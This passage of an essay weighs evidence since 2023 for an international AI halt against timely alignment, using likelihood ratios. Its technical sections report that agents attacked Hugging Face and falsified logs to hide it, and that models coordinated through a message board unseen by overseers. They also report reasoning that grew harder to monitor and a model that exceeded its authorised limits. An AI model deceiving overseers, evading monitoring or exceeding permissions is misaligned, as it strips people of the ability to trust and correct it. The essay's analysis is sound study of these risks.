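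A halt that covers only some countries should get less credit. The authors estimate that an American halt would gain around six months and a joint American and Chinese halt a couple of years, unless other countries join or somebody restrains them. The gain could be smaller still if companies stockpiled chips during the halt and used them all when it ended. The draft addresses this by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

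The early stages of MIRI's path to an agreement do not stop any AI development. A promise not to attack power grids with AI would be worth having, as are chatbots that refuse to help criminals. But MIRI does not accept well-behaved chatbots as progress towards aligning a superintelligence unless the method behind them would still work on a superintelligence. By the same rule, a diplomatic promise counts as progress towards a halt only if it makes governments more likely to adopt a halt or better able to enforce it.

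## How the evidence since 2023 bears on the two estimates

Since MIRI turned to policy, governments have made several diplomatic promises about AI, employees of AI companies have asked for a slower pace, and the news about controlling AI systems has been both good and bad. A person with consistent standards would revise the relevant estimate as much as each event warranted, even when the event counted against their own policy.

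### How much a piece of news should count

Statisticians measure the weight of evidence with the likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's old odds by this ratio gives its new odds.

Suppose that at the start of 2023 someone gave an enforced halt a 3 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 97. Politicians and the public then began to take the danger seriously. If this would happen in 80 per cent of the futures that lead to a halt and 40 per cent of those that don't, the odds double to 6 to 97, and the chance of a halt rises to 5.8 per cent.

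Very surprising news may barely change the chance of a halt. Suppose public interest like that of 2023 would appear in 10 per cent of the futures with a halt and 9 per cent of those without. Hardly anyone would have predicted it, but it would raise the chance of a halt only from 3 to 3.3 per cent. So when MIRI says the interest surprised it, we learn that it had misjudged the public, but not how much more likely a halt had become.

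### The attention of 2023

MIRI based its new hope on the reception of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Senate forum. All of these were signs of attention. Governments could hardly adopt a halt without paying attention first, so nearly every future with a halt would contain something similar. The ratio then depends on how often attention comes to nothing:

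- If 20 per cent of the futures without a halt contain this much attention, the ratio is about 5, and a 3 per cent chance becomes 13 per cent.
- If 80 per cent of them do, the ratio is about 1.25, and the chance becomes 3.7 per cent.

The smaller ratio seems closer to the truth for the statement and the forum. The executives who signed the statement promised nothing and went on building AI, and senators hold meetings about many things they never legislate on. The *TIME* article is better evidence because it asked readers to consider a halt itself, including airstrikes, and MIRI found many of their reactions sensible. But its traffic must also have included people who thought the idea absurd.

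A ratio of 2 for all three together would be generous but defensible. It would leave the chance of a halt at about 6 per cent, which is consistent with Bourgon's wording of January 2024, both "very unlikely to save us" and "a glimmer of hope".

The three events should not be counted separately. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, they would raise a 3 per cent chance to 20 per cent. But MIRI itself connected the change in public debate with developments such as the release of ChatGPT, and a single surge of interest probably lay behind all three events. Most of what MIRI has reported since then is further attention, which should not be counted separately either.

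### MIRI's account of its progress

In December, MIRI (2025) told its supporters, "The mission is going well." As evidence, it cited public discussion of the book, its own draft agreement, and more time spent with policymakers in Washington. The draft is useful, but MIRI could have written it even if no government was interested, so it is almost no evidence of political will.

MIRI was more careful in a fundraising appeal published a day earlier, which fairly presented the evidence as encouraging but weak. MIRI said that its conversations with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year before, and that some members of Congress had credited the book with influencing their thinking. It added that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action", and that media coverage was not the goal. It also wanted to hire somebody to measure which of its arguments and methods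 worked.

The news in 2026 was similar. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported that a clip from a talk by Soares at Harvard had spread widely on TikTok, and that a survey had compared the audience's views before and after the talk. Bourgon had gone to Yale to debate whether governments should ban superintelligence, but his opponent's travel was delayed and the event became a conversation. Ten years ago, few people would have come to such a debate. But people who attend a talk about extinction are not a representative sample of the public, and they are even less representative of the governments that would have to sign a treaty.

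In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had given much the same warning before and asked why this one spread so much further. MIRI responded with a post that began, "The global conversation on AI has begun." MIRI had good grounds for saying so, but such a late start also meant that three years of attention had led to little change in policy.

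### Voters and lawmakers

Support for a halt depends heavily on the question asked. Alexander says that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI are against it, but this figure leaves out everyone without an opinion and is not about a treaty. A voter might agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, but object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres or to bombing a data centre abroad. MIRI's halt might require voters to accept both. A poll that asked only whether superintelligence should wait would probably find wide support whether or not a halt eventually happened, so the ratio would be close to 1.

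Elections are better evidence than polls because politicians can lose their jobs in them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in November 2026 that the American midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. But "regulation" can mean anything from labelling rules to a halt, and the president, who would negotiate with China, has two years left in office.

Lawmakers elsewhere have gone further. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, another organisation that wants a treaty against superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who warn of extinction and want binding limits, up to and including a ban. In the autumn of 2025, former American officials as far apart politically as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon also called for a ban.

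This supports MIRI's premise that politicians can come to believe in the danger. But a British or Canadian legislator has very little to lose by supporting a ban, since most of the companies that would have to stop are American or Chinese. Miotti himself found "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation, and MIRI's plan requires the American and Chinese governments to act first.

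### Requests from the AI companies

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies published a statement about the pace of AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark signed the statement, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic also endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

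The signatories were asking for the means to slow AI down later. That is close to the "off switch" MIRI has proposed as a fallback since January 2024, and much less than a halt. Their request is still better evidence for a halt than the extinction statement of 2023, because it is specific, it mentions international action, and many of the signatories could lose money if governments ever used those means.

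Executives can also talk about pacing to avoid something stricter. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in Congress that the petition was very important. When one asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, he replied, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration," but he accepted the need to "pace" AI as it became more capable. Zvi reproduced the exchange in *AI #179 Part 2*.

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The other two could lead towards a halt, but they depend on competitors and governments. By late November Anthropic was selling shares to the public, which gives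 it more investors to answer to if it slows down.

*Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes Soares accusing one of Amodei's earlier essays of "softpedaling" the danger by giving it only "one throwaway line" about losing control of AI. This counts against the idea that MIRI treats any friendly remark about AI risk as political progress.

### Washington and Beijing

MIRI's best evidence comes from diplomacy, where expectations were very low. American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China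 to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives this history and quotes an AI policy specialist who said in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China.

Four months later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the arrangement a dialogue on "super intelligence", but according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), it said the leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue may therefore cover any kind of AI, and may be less close to MIRI's concerns than its name suggests.

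For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked specialists how the channel might work. One expected that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A likely case would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Another specialist, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

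A channel like this is an early step on the path MIRI suggests towards a treaty. Officials would learn to share sensitive information by using it, and the reporting rules behind it would help inspectors later. But rivals also set up such channels without intending to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and their combined stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the 1980s. If a channel would appear in 75 per cent of the futures with a halt and 50 per cent of those without one, its appearance multiplies the odds of a halt by 1.5.

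The governments planned another round of talks for November. In a speech reported on 11 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before their release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange could help inspectors one day. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate round of talks that month.

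They agreed there that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Bessent put it afterwards in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This restricts how armies use AI, but both countries could keep the promise and still build a superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on safety, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and mentions only a Chinese statement that the two sides would cooperate more on AI.

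Three days before the summit, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule shows that the government is willing to control chips, as a halt would require, but Washington uses that control to stay ahead of China. Each new restriction also gives Beijing more reason to distrust American proposals for limits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect any American proposal to limit a capability of being a trap.

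### Alarm without a halt

Both governments seem to have responded more to events than to arguments. American officials attributed the talks to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. MIRI had allowed for this in 2024, when it said that a disaster might make politicians more receptive. But leaders feared Mythos as a weapon that somebody could own, and a halt requires them to fear that superintelligence would kill its owner.

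The response fits that kind of fear. The Trump administration introduced voluntary reviews of new models before release, according to Miotti, and used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos. Governments treat valuable weapons this way. In terms of Grace's model, these leaders may still expect the builder to win, which would give them more reason to race than before.

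A more relevant accident followed in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents did something OpenAI had not asked for, which is much closer to MIRI's warning. But when Altman visited Congress soon afterwards and a reporter asked whether the attack had come up, he answered "not really". By the autumn, VOA was citing the attack as an example of the danger in its report on the incident channel.

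Trump has spoken against a halt. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September, but it is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). If a president would speak against a halt like this in 30 per cent of the futures that lead to one and 50 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 0.6, slightly more than enough to cancel the gain from the dialogue with China.

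MIRI's answer to bad political news is that policies often lack political will until they suddenly have it. This is sometimes true, but it means that such news counts for almost nothing as evidence against a treaty. If a president's refusal is weak evidence of what governments might do after a later crisis, then the lack of a breakthrough in alignment is also weak evidence of whether the next idea will work. MIRI would have to discount both kinds of disappointment or neither, unless it can show that surprises are more common in politics than in alignment research.

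### The technical record

The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence about alignment. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Zvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months during training, OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the attack.

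Such an accident counts against the hope that companies would use a good method carefully, and against the assumption that people will notice when AIs begin to cooperate against them. It is not strong evidence that alignment is out of reach, because careless supervision could cause it even if good methods existed, and engineers can now close the message board and study what happened.

OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, which bears more directly on the methods. Kraus's idea of having cheap language models monitor more powerful ones works only while the powerful models' reasoning is legible. If that reasoning becomes less legible as models improve, the method will work least well on the most capable models, where people need it most.

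The shelving of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to interpret. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is bad news about alignment, because it means OpenAI had not solved a fairly basic problem of control. But OpenAI's tests found the problem and the company gave up a planned release because of it, which is good news about whether institutions can hold back. The two roughly cancel out when estimating the chance of aligning a superintelligence.

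People at the AI companies do not claim to have solved alignment. Miotti quotes Amodei as saying that we understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment admitted after Coxon resigned that the company had no clear way to align such powerful systems. People who follow the field already knew that alignment was unsolved, so these admissions should change few estimates.

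Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten target alignment failures. This matters because Kraus hopes that AI systems will do much of the remaining alignment research, a hope Plan A also expresses. If machines can already repair known faults, much of that work could soon require few resources.

MIRI has a principled reason to give the result little weight. Researchers can target only faults that somebody has already recognised, whereas MIRI fears faults that appear only in systems strong enough to hide them. Reducing a fault can also leave its cause in place. On MIRI's view, such a success might appear in 90 per cent of the futures where alignment works and 85 per cent of those where it fails, a ratio of about 1.06. Someone who expects automated research to carry over to stronger systems might put the second figure at 45 per cent,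 for a ratio of 2. The two sides can therefore honestly draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

### Failures that confirm and successes that don't count

MIRI would be harder to defend if it discounted successes in present systems but counted failures in full. In a discussion of MIRI's funding in 2025, one of its employees wrote that its core predictions about present-day AI were "being borne out", and gave deception and hacking as examples. The employee also thought the previous ten years had, on the whole, strengthened the case for concern.

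Suppose that such failures would appear in 95 per cent of the futures where alignment is out of reach and 80 per cent of those where researchers solve it in time. Seeing them lowers a 1 per cent chance of success to 0.84 per cent. Honest systems would then appear in 5 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, so seeing them instead would have raised the chance to almost 4 per cent. A failure that nearly everyone expected should move an estimate only slightly, and anyone who cites the failures as confirmation has to accept that a long record of good behaviour should move it much more.

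MIRI could reasonably object that a deceptive AI would also behave well while people were watching. But this objection weakens the evidence from both good and bad behaviour. If the theory predicts bad behaviour from some dangerous systems and good behaviour from others, neither kind of behaviour can support it very strongly.

A critic in the same discussion raised a related charge, also made in Collier's review, that MIRI's conclusion stayed the same after neural networks succeeded, even though Yudkowsky had doubted they would lead to advanced AI. Yudkowsky has admitted that mistake. The employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument, because even a machine that people had designed by hand and thoroughly understood would be hard to align. Neural networks, the employee said, made alignment harder still because people grow them without understanding the result.

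This reply is consistent. If learning that AI would be grown lowers the chance of alignment, learning that people would write it by hand should have raised that chance, and by the employee's account it would have. MIRI would be at fault only if it would have called either discovery bad news.

### What MIRI has promised to concede

In its 2024 update, MIRI wrote that if a "stereotypical" MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it and move on. In the discussion that followed, a participant who spoke of MIRI as "we" said they wanted to argue against illusory progress in alignment, but also to "directly acknowledge real major alignment progress" as a reason to be less confident in a shutdown. They added that people should hold MIRI's bad predictions against it.

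The promise is fair, and it links the two estimates in the right way, since real progress would also weaken leaders' reasons to keep a treaty. But nobody defined "real" or "major", so MIRI could reject every success as illusory without breaking the promise.

MIRI could avoid that suspicion by stating in advance what result would raise its estimate, and by how much. For example, researchers might develop a method on one model and then apply it unchanged to a much more capable one, in which an independent team had hidden faults of kinds the researchers had never seen. MIRI would raise its estimate if the method found and removed most of the faults. The test would measure whether safety carries over to stronger systems, which MIRI doubts, though it would not reproduce the first critical try, since nobody would die if the method failed.

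MIRI could do the same for politics, for example by saying how much its hope would fall if the two governments still had no common rules for reporting incidents by the end of 2027. It has not published a number for either route.

In early November 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's updates page covered the global conversation about AI, a book giveaway, China's statements on AI governance, a news channel and a workshop on technical governance. MIRI's followers would hear much more about small signs of political movement than about small advances in alignment. An advocacy group is likely to write about its campaign, though, and a list of posts doesn't show how MIRI would judge a particular experiment.

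### Whether small steps should count equally

MIRI can defend some of this difference, because political steps can build on one another, whereas an alignment method that works on a weak AI may fail on a stronger one. A politician who comes to fear superintelligence can vote for inspections the following year, and a government that has learned to report accidents can later report training runs.

But diplomatic steps do not always build on one another either. The talks of 2023 and the nuclear agreement of 2024 led to little until a frightening new model appeared. A hotline could reduce the pressure for a treaty if leaders felt they had dealt with the problem. MIRI warned in its communications strategy that ordinary politics would turn a halt into an ineffective compromise. By that argument, a small agreement deserves credit only if it makes a real halt more likely, just as a small technical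 result deserves credit only if it makes an aligned superintelligence more likely.

The table gives a rough likelihood ratio for each item. A ratio above 1 raises an estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The ratios are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

| Evidence | Enforced halt | Alignment in time |
|---|---|---|
| Public and political attention in 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| Further attention, including the book, Coxon and the midterms | 1.2 | 1 |
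| The employees' statement and Amodei's essay | 1.5 | 1 |
| The American and Chinese dialogue | 1.5 | 1 |
| The voluntary accord and Trump's refusal to put on "brakes" | 0.6 | 1 |
| Automated researchers mitigate ten alignment failures | 1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning becomes harder to monitor | 1 | 0.8 |
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 1 | 1 |
| Neither a treaty nor a solution after three and a half years | 0.65 | 0.65 |
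| All of these together | 2.5 | 0.56 |

The 0.65 accounts for delay the same way on both routes. If success were equally likely to come at any time in a ten-year period, it would already have come in 35 per cent of the successful futures. The total for the halt is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes the items are independent, and several of them stem from the same alarm.

On these figures, a person who gave a halt a 3 per cent chance at the start of 2023 should now give it about 7 per cent. What they should think of alignment depends on where they began:

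| Chance of alignment at the start of 2023 | Chance now | Likelier route then | Likelier route now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | The halt | The halt |
| 10% | 6% | Alignment | The halt, narrowly |
| 30% | 19% | Alignment | Alignment |

The news would not have changed the ranking for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, or for someone fairly hopeful about alignment. It could have changed it for someone in between, but only if they gave some credit to the small political steps. If they ignored all of those steps, from the book to the dialogue with China, as MIRI tends to ignore small technical results, they would still put the chance of a halt at about 3 per cent and rank alignment first.
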